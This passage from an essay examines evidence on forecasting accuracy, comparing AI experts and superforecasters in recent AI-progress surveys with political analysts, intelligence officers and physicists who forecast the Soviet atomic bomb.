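Noise may account for some of this, because 38 questions on overlapping subjects measure skill imperfectly. But in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people's results on only 20 questions predicted their accuracy better than their test scores and education did. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores may simply involve different considerations from forecasting extinction. Either way, neither an AI researcher who foresaw recent progress nor a superforecaster who was right about hydrogen can cite that success as strong evidence for a particular view of the risks.

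### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded people's views just before ChatGPT appeared. The institute now collects more recent views through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. LEAP is therefore one of the few sources that could be used to separate technical researchers' forecasts from those of other experts.

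The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Economists and machine-learning experts also gave nearly identical forecasts for METR's trial of coding tools. Either technical knowledge changes people's expectations of AI very little, or economists and policy specialists soon learn the relevant parts of it too. Individuals could still differ in accuracy even if group averages are similar, and no accuracy scores by profession appear to be available yet.

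The few forecasts that can already be compared with events were mostly too low. In late 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, which makes the result less dramatic. Earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different problems. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

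Progress in mathematics may have surprised the panel as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The proof came 14 years before the deadline, which suggests that the experts had expected slower progress, although it doesn't contradict a 60% forecast.

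Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts on every question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, held in April and May, that asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050.

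The survey also asked how long such tasks could be by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. Superforecasters also gave the earliest median date, 2028, for AI to beat them at forecasting, though Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's summary of their views.

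One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked people to predict how the panel itself would later judge what had happened. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the institute first reported the answers as if people had given the probability of each scenario. The institute has since corrected its wording. The AGI question similarly asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To answer such questions well, a forecaster needs to understand both AI and other experts.

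LEAP now includes questions about institutions too. Those for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model and whether large economies would become less democratic. If the institute scores the answers by profession, it could at last compare how well computer scientists and policy specialists forecast what governments do, using the same questions.

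### Yearly surveys of AI progress

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran an open forecasting survey whose answers are now known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Respondents as a group expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

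The table compares the median forecasts with the results. The last column uses the ranges that some forecasters gave as 80% likely to contain the answer.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
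| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 66%, later revised to 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters' ranges contained the result 81% of the time on the five technical tests, almost exactly as often as they should, but only 65% of the time on revenue and public opinion. The forecasters predicted about half the revenue that companies earned and about three times as much public worry as there was. We would expect this pattern if people who follow AI closely understand the technology better than they understand markets and voters.

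The difference may have other causes. Everyone was forecasting the same two social outcomes, so one extraordinary year for revenue could account for most of it. The survey had also given an outdated starting figure for revenue. With the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which was still far too low. Epoch AI thinks forecasters may have done worse on social effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Nobody asked a matched group of economists or pollsters the same questions, and they might have been just as wrong.

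Forecasters were asked three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of a danger from its models, and it did so in all three cases. The median forecasts were 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with making biological and similar weapons. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Forecasters had to judge both the models' abilities and OpenAI's willingness to report them. Many thought that models would not give amateurs meaningful help in making such weapons, which was more a technical mistake than a political one.

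Several of the people near the top specialise in the future of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its own staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. A small organisation would not usually do that well by luck, though the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names. These specialists' ranks are little evidence of how well researchers who run experiments can forecast AI. Even Cotra forecast revenue of only about $17 billion, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

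People who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over a year or so did not support either side of the larger argument.

### Whether superforecasters know enough about AI

The tournament's results started a dispute about whose forecasts of AI deserve attention. Critics of the superforecasters argue that a good record on elections and wars doesn't carry over to AI. Most educated people pick up some knowledge of politics from the news, but in 2022 few people outside the field knew in any detail what language models could do. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many others dismissed recent progress as another round of hype and were hard to persuade to look more closely. Someone who had interviewed professional forecasters about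 AI said that many knew almost nothing about the arguments for expecting drastic change and weren't curious about them.

The critics also distrust comparison classes, the superforecasters' main tool. These work well when similar events have happened often, as with elections. No past technology has caused human extinction, so treating AI as another technology makes the risk look tiny. Some critics think AI should instead be compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species, which makes the risk look large. A forecaster can't choose between these classes by counting cases, because the choice depends on what future AI systems will be like.

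Defenders of superforecasters reply that AI researchers don't have the relevant record either. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments, armies and companies respond, and a software researcher has no special knowledge of any of them. Nobody has a proven record in all of AI engineering, regulation and the spread of new technology. Defenders add that people who become experts on AI risk often found the danger convincing beforehand, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence. They also argue that critics who dismiss superforecasters for rejecting good arguments are relying on their own view of which arguments are good.

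Later surveys partly support both sides. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. But by 2026 they expected some technical milestones sooner than the experts did, so within four years many of them seem to have made up for whatever they lacked. This fits Nanda's view that strategists need only modest technical knowledge. It also shows the harm in lacking that knowledge at the wrong moment, since a government that relied on the superforecasters in 2022 would have prepared for slower progress than occurred.

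More technical knowledge might not settle the argument about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

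In a pilot study, METR and the institute tried to separate the technical part of the disagreement from the social part. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups almost agreed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%.

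The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what such progress would do to the world. The study asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate for each event was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap did not close.

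The study had only 18 participants, too few for the exact figures to mean much. Only five of the experts had an advanced degree in the field or research experience in machine learning, so the study doesn't show what AI researchers in general think. But it suggests that much of the dispute is about how society would respond to a given advance, where experiments on AI models offer limited guidance. The experts might answer that this is still a technical question, since most of them took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and thought that AGI would transform the supply of energy. The superforecasters doubted this because they expected physical limits and human decisions to slow everything down. Deciding between them requires knowing both what such a system could invent and how quickly people would let it build power stations.

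## How accurate professional analysts of politics and society are

If strategic judgement is a separate skill, people who practise it for a living should be better at it than others. Studies have scored forecasts by political scientists, intelligence analysts, officials and sociologists. None of these studies tested AI researchers, but they show how much professional knowledge of politics and society adds to accuracy, and so how much accuracy a researcher loses without it.

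### *Expert Political Judgment*

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from professional analysts of politics or economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 forecasts, according to an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a governing party would lose ground, gain ground or stay where it was at the next election.

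The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone.

These results led to the popular belief that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject this reading and complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that the design also made random guessing look too good, because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. The experts therefore got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. This criticism doesn't excuse the experts' poor showing against the simple rule, which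 was tested on the same questions.

Experts forecasting inside their own specialism also did no better than those forecasting outside it. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes", but Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, checked the book for their review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that they were also experts with doctorates. A group of amateurs, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than either group of experts.

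General knowledge of politics mattered a great deal, but detailed knowledge of one region added little to it. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowing more than an attentive reader of a good news magazine doesn't help much. An AI researcher who reads such a magazine may forecast politics about as well as a professor of politics, while one who doesn't may be closer to the level of the undergraduates.

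Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy, while their qualifications, ideology and access to secret information did not. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, though the Good Judgment Project later found a much weaker link between thinking style and accuracy. Foxes also changed their minds more readily when an outcome surprised them. They revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount their own earlier statements implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

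Hedgehogs did badly as individuals, but Collins reports that the average of their forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes were in different directions. An audience that hears several hedgehogs with opposing theories can therefore learn something from them. However, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts who appeared most in the news media tended to be less accurate than lesser-known colleagues.

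### Canadian intelligence analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reported a much more favourable result for working analysts than Tetlock's book had reported for experts nine years earlier. The study scored 1,514 forecasts from the internal reports of a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011 and gave each one a numerical probability. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the unit then established what had happened.

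The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the standard split shows where it came from:

0.074 = 0.240 (uncertainty) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination)

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty by telling apart events that would and wouldn't happen, compared with about a fifth for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

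The small miscalibration came mostly from too little confidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

Senior analysts were also more accurate than junior ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts. There were only fifteen analysts, so the difference could partly reflect which countries each of them covered.

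Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two studies were too different to compare. The earlier experts did worst on long-range questions, often about events five or more years away. The Canadians made 96% of their forecasts about the coming year, including 59% about the next six months. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, while the Canadians had to defend their forecasts to managers. The best teams in the Good Judgment Project had scored about as well as the Canadians over similar periods.

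Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that the Canadians' questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts were nearly certain and correct, scoring 0 or 0.01. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate each question's difficulty, and the analysts did well even on the harder ones. But the raters already knew the outcomes, which often makes events look more predictable.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether easy topics explained these results, using 2,013 more forecasts, which the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It found the same strong discrimination and underconfidence, and no support for that explanation. For instance, forecasts that the reports presented as authoritative key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

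Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that Tetlock wrote the questions for his experts, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts and could leave out whatever they had no idea about. Some analysts also wrote vaguely, and Mandel and Barnes excluded a fifth of the numerical forecasts because nobody could say whether they had come true. Scoring those forecasts roughly and including them raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

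Good judgement includes knowing which questions one can answer, so the analysts deserve some credit for choosing their questions well. Klein admired similar restraint in engineers and weather forecasters. A researcher speaking at a conference gives up this advantage by answering whatever the audience asks.

An analyst drafted each forecast, often consulted colleagues and other officials, and then had a manager review it. The study therefore shows that political forecasting over a few months can be very accurate, but not how accurate the same analysts would have been alone.

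### National security officials answering quickly

Jeffrey Friedman tested such professionals without that support in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries at four military colleges. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

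The officials were extremely overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were completely certain. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They were even more overconfident on the smaller number of questions about future events.

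The officials knew something about the subject, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Assigning 90% to statements that are true 57% of the time gives an average score of 0.354, while assigning 57% gives 0.245 (lower is better). Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

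A career in national security did not seem to reduce overconfidence. The 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials.

The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. The wording of a question about the future could therefore change an expert's answer by several percentage points.

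Friedman gave a random group of officials a description, which took two minutes to read, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of this small improvement came from greater caution, and the group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

The table compares the conditions of the three studies.

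| | Tetlock's experts | Canadian analysts | Friedman's officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The researcher | The analysts | The researcher |
| Period covered | Mostly one to five years ahead | Mostly under a year ahead | Mostly the present |
| Working conditions | Alone and anonymous | Reviewed by managers | A short survey |
| Typical mistake | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Severe overconfidence |

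All three groups were professionals, but their results were very different. The conditions under which someone makes a judgement may therefore matter as much as their profession. An AI researcher or a political expert answering a question after a talk works under conditions most like those of Friedman's officials.

### The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The best-known argument against professional analysts is that amateurs using public information beat them by 30%. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* made the claim public in November 2013, when he reported leaked results from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. People have since cited it as proof that superforecasters are better than experts.

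Leech and Yagudin traced the figure to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the project's volunteers with US intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The analysts traded in a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, and its prices had a Brier score of 0.23. The volunteers' best score was 0.15, about 35% lower.

That score came from a formula that combined the latest forecasts of selected volunteers, gave more weight to those with better records and test results, and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' market forecasts were not adjusted this way. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), a later article by Leech and Yagudin, says that a fair comparison reduced the volunteers' lead to about 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably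 worse than the analysts.

The study also had no group made up only of superforecasters. In a reply to the review, Tim Oliver pointed out that the formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin at first disagreed, because a paper co-written by Mellers and Tetlock had described the result as a victory for superforecasters. They then reworded the review, and a few days later the company Good Judgment confirmed that there was no superforecaster-only group.

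The tournament also did not test experts on their own subjects. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for government, noted that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions ranged across the world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble as a break from their usual work. Analysts may also have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. Oliver added that the volunteers received $150 gift cards for their year's work, which could have made them try harder. Nobody has separated these effects from the effect of the formula.

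Even comparing the analysts' market with their own reports is difficult, because reports use words and markets use numbers. In one attempt, a few readers translated reports into probabilities. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, although they read the same kind of reports. Mandel objected, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, that the translations closely followed the readers' personal forecasts. The study may have measured the readers' skill as much as the analysts'.

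Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on the experts' own subject. On 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and people who were both forecasters and experts did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

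Professionals can also know things that outsiders don't. In early December 2021, US intelligence agencies warned of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and they later called the risk very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, days before the invasion. Leech and Yagudin still expect the best forecasters to beat experts who have no training in probability by 10% or more, but they think the evidence comparing top forecasters with top experts is too limited to show which group is better.

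### Predicting decisions in conflicts

Many strategic questions depend on how one party will respond to another. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether experts can predict such responses. They described real conflicts to people and asked them to pick the decision that ended each one. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over water.

*Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, across eight conflicts. The experts were confident, but they did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones.

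In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested how well people could predict decisions in nine conflicts by imagining the other side's point of view, as advisers often recommend. Students were right 33% of the time and the experts, who were postgraduates at a naval college, 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students instead played the people involved and negotiated with one another, the outcomes matched the real decisions 60% of the time.

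Role-playing probably helps because each move depends on the last, and one person struggles to work out a long chain of reactions alone. If so, an organisation that wants to know how governments will respond to a new AI system may gain more from an afternoon of role-play than from choosing its expert carefully. But the participants worked from short descriptions that disguised the better-known conflicts. A diplomat who knows the real ministers might have an advantage that the experiments removed.

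### Forecasting social change

Social scientists study slower changes, such as trends in prejudice and happiness, for which they often have years of data. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that tested whether this helps them predict. The organisers gave teams of scientists more than three years of monthly American data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast monthly values for May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with more recent data.

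On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those of 802 members of the public who had received the same data. The scientists did better on four of the twelve measures: life satisfaction, polarisation, and two measures of how strongly people associate careers with men or women. The organisers also made forecasts using the past average, random steps from the latest figure, and a straight line through the data. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three of these simple methods on only one measure.

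The period was unusually hard to forecast because the COVID-19 pandemic had just begun. With six more months of data, the scientists beat all three simple methods on five measures. But at least one simple method still did about as well or better on eight measures, and a straight line predicted polarisation considerably better than the scientists did.

Scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, belonged to an interdisciplinary team, used simpler models, and based their forecasts on past data. The link with expertise contrasts with Tetlock's finding that specialism made no difference, but the teams chose their own subjects and methods, so other differences between them may explain the link. A technical researcher could easily apply simpler models and past data to a social question, but could not so easily bring knowledge of the subject.

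Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second. Many teams may have won by luck or with methods that suited only one stage of the pandemic.

### Forecasts over 25 years

None of these studies covers the decades that matter most in arguments about AI, but Tetlock had also asked some of his experts for much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances that borders would change. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

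Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and have known causes, whereas nobody can expect to name the US president 25 years ahead. The paper counts people as specialists if they had a relevant postgraduate education and saw the subject as central to their work.

On nuclear weapons, specialists beat generalists over every time range. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a commentary the team published the following year, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case of proliferation than to a case of non-proliferation. Specialists did so 98% of the time over five years and 97% over 25 years, while generalists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, specialists had no clear advantage, and the figure fell from about 86% to 75% for both groups.

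The table shows the average 25-year forecasts for some of the countries.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Across all 23 countries, the specialists' average forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.03 and the generalists' about 0.055. Forecasting the base rate of 13% for every country would have scored 0.11. So even the generalists knew a good deal, and the specialists' knowledge roughly halved the remaining error.

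The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most where events follow causes fairly regularly, but not so regularly that everyone can see the pattern. A country needs both the means and a motive to build a bomb, and specialists can judge these better than other people can. Borders change for reasons that vary from place to place, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada equally well. Etel Solingen, another political scientist, thinks the generalists assumed that any threatened country able to build a bomb would do so, while the specialists also considered domestic politics and the effect of sanctions.

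These results count against Kahneman and Klein's view that long-term political forecasts have almost no validity, at least for slow-moving subjects. But only three countries proliferated, the samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. A different history could also have changed the result. If Iran alone had built a bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, because they had rated that risk higher. But Tetlock and colleagues think the lead would have vanished if an Iranian bomb had led its neighbours to build their own.

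Specialists might have a similar advantage in forecasting which countries will build the most powerful AI systems, since that may also depend on means and motives. Forecasting what those systems will do to the world is different, because specialists have no past cases to learn from.

### Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

People who need advice now can't wait 25 years to score their advisers' forecasts. Old forecasts are often no help because many were too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Accuracy on short-range questions is easier to measure, but in the 2022 tournament it was almost unrelated to people's views of long-run risks.

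An alternative is to score people on how well they predict another skilled group's forecasts. Suppose two teams of good forecasters estimate the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 without communicating, and each earns a prize for coming close to the other's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for the truth, its obvious answer is its own best estimate.

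*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. The method can therefore make people think as carefully as a normal scoring rule does, even when nobody will learn the answer for decades.

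Scoring people on how well they predict another group's forecasts can't show that the group is right. Someone who believes a disaster has a 10% chance but expects the other team to say 2% would lose points for answering honestly, so their best answer is 2%. In 2022, anyone scored on matching the superforecasters would have lost points for giving the AI experts' higher estimate of the chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, which it later did.

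*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, proposes using the same approach for other things that nobody can score directly, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a policy would reduce a risk. This could reveal who understands other people's arguments. Nanda similarly recommends learning other views well enough to argue for them. But if the judges share a blind spot, this approach will give the best scores to people who share it.

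It is also possible to check whether someone's probabilities are consistent with one another. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, then

chance of at least one war in *T* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A risk of 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Many people underestimate how quickly such risks add up, and some effectively give 1% as the risk for the whole century.

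Good forecasters can fail this kind of test. Tetlock asked some of his experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a single question and then as a set of detailed scenarios. The probabilities they gave the scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%. The foxes did worst, at 209%, apparently because they could imagine so many ways for things to happen. After the totals were corrected, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

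Consistency is somewhat related to accuracy, since Mandel and others have improved forecasts by adjusting them to remove contradictions. A researcher's mathematical training should also help most with this part of long-range judgement. But it is consistent to put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and 63% over a century, and equally consistent to put it at 0.01% a year and 1% over a century. Choosing between these estimates takes knowledge of governments, weapons and past crises.

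## People whose research and forecasts can both be checked

Averages over hundreds of forecasters can hide a few people who are outstanding at both research and strategy. Some well-known people have research records and public forecasts that outsiders can compare. One such case can show that a combination of skills is possible, but not how common it is.

Even if the two skills were unrelated, 1% of the top 1% of researchers would also be in the top 1% for strategy, which is ten people in a city of 100,000 adults. With a correlation of 0.6, about 2.5% of those top researchers would still be below average at strategy. Anyone looking for a brilliant researcher with superb foresight, or one with hardly any, will probably find an example.

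People also remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest. If a hundred people guess when something will happen and each has a 5% chance of being right by luck, about five will seem unusually skilled afterwards. When a forecast is vague, the forecaster's admirers and critics can each choose the reading they like. People often judge a forecaster's whole career by one famous forecast, which is very weak evidence of skill.

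### The Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, American leaders wanted to know how soon the Soviet Union would have its own. This was a relatively easy technological forecast. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that it concerned a single rival and a device whose details the Americans already knew. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

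| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, general in charge of the US bomb project | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably the later date | 11–16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About 1947 | Nearly two years too early |
| Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists | March 1946 | About 1951 | One to two years too late |
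| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | October 1946 | 1950–53 | Up to four years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 | At least two years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | Four years too late |

Seitz and Bethe had both worked on the American bomb, and Bethe later won a Nobel Prize. Their estimate was far more accurate than the one Groves gave the Senate, although Groves was the only person who knew every part of the project. Groves had also given other figures that autumn, including 7 to 10 years in September and 5 to 20 years in October, so quoting only his Senate figure, the worst of the three, exaggerates the difference.

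The physicists' estimate is also open to interpretation. They wrote that "any one of several determined foreign nations" could repeat the American work in about five years. Time's *Science Striking Twelve*, published just after news of the Soviet test, counted from Hiroshima. By that count the Soviets had taken a little over four years, and the article called some of the early guesses remarkably accurate. Gordin counts from 1946, which makes the estimate less impressive.

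Seitz and Bethe estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in five years. Their article also covered France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina. France first tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the other three never did. As a forecast of what governments would do, "five years" would have been wrong for five of the six countries. Seitz and Bethe made no such forecast, so they succeeded only on the technical part of the question.

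Other eminent physicists did worse. Compton, a Nobel laureate whose laboratory had built the first nuclear reactor, said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1948 that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted this was a bad guess. Research skill can hardly explain why Bethe came closer than Oppenheimer.

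Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that the analysts responsible for the CIA's forecasts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the bomb project, so the forecasts do not show what happens when officials replace scientists. The analysts also learned in early 1947 that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, roughly a hundred times the entire US production rate. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons of it a month.

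The analysts rejected that figure because pre-war geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. Steury suggests that people from a field that relies on hard data may have been unused to working with reports from informants, while a CIA scientist of the time blamed overconfidence. If Steury is right, scientific training made these analysts worse at the strategic part of their job. Their estimates grew more precise and less accurate. Five days before the test, they still gave mid-1953 as the probable date.

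Historians still disagree about the causes. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on a history of atomic intelligence, two reviewers blame the exclusion of scientists from government after the war. A third thinks such a secretive state was too hard to observe. The analysts' own backgrounds count against the first explanation. So does the fact that many scientists also believed a backward dictatorship couldn't build a bomb quickly.

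Gordin thinks the more accurate physicists were partly right for the wrong reasons. They saw the physics as the main obstacle, and knew from meetings before the war that Soviet physicists were good enough to overcome it. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, saw industry as the main obstacle. He also knew the United States and its allies had secretly taken control of 97% of the world's known uranium. The shortage of ore and the ruined factories slowed the Soviets more than anything else, as Groves expected. But Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first however much civilians suffered, and neither Groves nor the physicists had allowed for that.

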